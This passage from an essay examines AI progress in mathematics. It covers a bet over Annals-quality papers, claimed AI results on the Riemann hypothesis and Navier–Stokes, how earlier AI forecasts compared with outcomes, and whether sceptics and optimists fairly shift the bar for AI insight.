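Only Hassabis's target explicitly requires original thought. A system could reach several of the others and still fail a clean Einstein test.

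### A bet about a top journal

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. Besiroglu would win if, by 2030, AI could write number theory papers on its own that Litt judged as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt $750. With those stakes, Besiroglu would profit on average if AI's chance of succeeding was above 25%.

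Litt conceded in August 2026, less than 18 months later, just after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. AI hadn't yet met the terms, but he expected it to very soon. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but now said this was definitely untrue. The models were doing only a small part of what mathematicians do, and were making up for missing human skills with superhuman abilities elsewhere. That part has probably grown since, because the claims about Navier–Stokes and Riemann came later.

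Terence Tao's descriptions changed quickly too. In September 2024 he compared working with OpenAI's o1 model to advising a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student. A year later he made his forecast about thousands of conjectures, which OpenAI's October 2026 release tested. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) groups the released results into 372 problems, about 9% of those attempted, and notes that OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372. The kind of result Tao forecast therefore arrived quickly, though the number solved was in the hundreds rather than the thousands.

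Other mathematicians' judgements went out of date within months. Lauren Williams said in Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (February 2026) that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap". She was right to add "at least at the moment", because the unit-distance result appeared in May. After the October release, thezvi quoted the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a person who had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would instantly have earned a Fields Medal. Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that the full Riemann proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

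In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Kit Yates suggests that people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. He compares it to AlphaGo's move 37. AlphaGo had no partner to suggest where to look, so the comparison leaves out Alpöge's part in the work. The proof may also be weak evidence of other abilities. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility of models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

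### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that advances the leaders predicted would take six months usually took six to 18 months.

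AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. Of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The table combines examples from both sources.

| Prediction | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | OpenAI claimed Navier–Stokes in September 2026 |
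| Score on FrontierMath (Todd, August 2025) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd, August 2025) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | By 2025 | Missed |
| AI agents join the workforce (Altman) | In 2025 | Missed |
| AI is smarter than any human (Musk) | By the end of 2025 | Missed |

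The two verdicts are compatible because they rest on different standards and different predictions. The Ledger covers the most prominent predictions and counts them as missed once their deadlines pass, whereas Todd is lenient about a delay of a year. The forecasts that proved too slow are mostly about well-defined problems that a computer or an expert can grade, while three of the four that the Ledger lists as missed are about jobs, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic growth yet.

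The forecast about Millennium problems was the worst, off by about 28 years. It also fits oddly with another answer in the AI Impacts survey, a median of 2042 for machines outperforming people at every task. A researcher could believe that machines would overtake mathematicians and still need another 12 years to solve such a problem, but it seems more likely that few people had compared the two answers. Todd also did badly, giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

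In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did correctly predict that AI would make this kind of progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called the forecast "pure fantasy". But this record is a poor guide to when AI will pass an Einstein test, because none of these forecasts was about choosing a question or finding a new physical principle.

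### Is it fair to move the standard?

Optimists complain that sceptics raise the standard whenever AI meets it. In 2025 Kevin Buzzard said in Live Science that no AI system had ever told mathematicians something interesting that they didn't already know, but by the summer of 2026 AI systems had done so. Yet when Claude found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Andrew Blumberg, one of the organisers of First Proof, said that it was exactly the kind of thing he would expect AI to do. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that he thinks searching through many polynomials is hard for people but not for machines.

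Raising a standard can be good science. Each time Young changed his corridor, he removed a clue that the rats might have been using. Litt, who conceded his bet, can also reasonably ask for more now. He had treated an *Annals* paper as a sign of general mathematical ability, but found that a model could get close to producing one without that ability.

Changing the standard for insight becomes evasion when the only reason for the change is that AI met the old standard. Suppose a sceptic was 80% sure that language models lacked insight, and gave them a 2% chance of settling the Riemann hypothesis by 2027 if they lacked it and a 30% chance if they had it. If a model then produced a proof by 2027, the 80% should fall to about 21% (0.016 ÷ 0.076). The sceptic could avoid that drop by deciding that 2% was too low. This is legitimate if the reason is how the model found the proof, for instance by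 only combining existing techniques. If the sceptic raises the figure just because the proof exists, no result could ever count against the original belief.

*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) defines a proof as something that people can share, understand and gain insight from. By this definition, Alpöge and Claude did not prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. The worry behind the definition is much older than the announcement, although adopting it just afterwards looks convenient. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by having a computer check well over a thousand cases, and philosophers argued about whether a proof that nobody could check by hand was really a proof.

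Still, their definition depends on what readers have understood rather than on what the system did. If Michael Rubinstein and others produce a readable explanation, the 17 million lines will go from not being a proof to being the source of one, without having changed. The Week reports a related objection from Cheng, who compares the achievement to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter. That may be a good reason to value how a result is reached, but the system did reach it.

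Wolf's standard is harder to dismiss as an excuse because he said in 2025, before these results, that even a very elegant proof wouldn't meet it. Similarly, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, says people had named the Riemann hypothesis "in advance, as the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", according to Understanding AI. It's reasonable to take a warning sign seriously when people agreed on it beforehand, even though they may have been wrong about what other abilities a system would need to solve the problem.

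Optimists can also change the standard, by making it easier. The researchers who told Cybernews that AGI already exists used a definition that doesn't require any discoveries. The cutoff in Hassabis's test has also changed between tellings, and 程 gives another, 1901, with Einstein's 1905 papers as the goal. A developer whose system passed the version with the latest cutoff could announce AGI while sceptics insisted on the earliest, so both sides would need to agree on the rules before the test.
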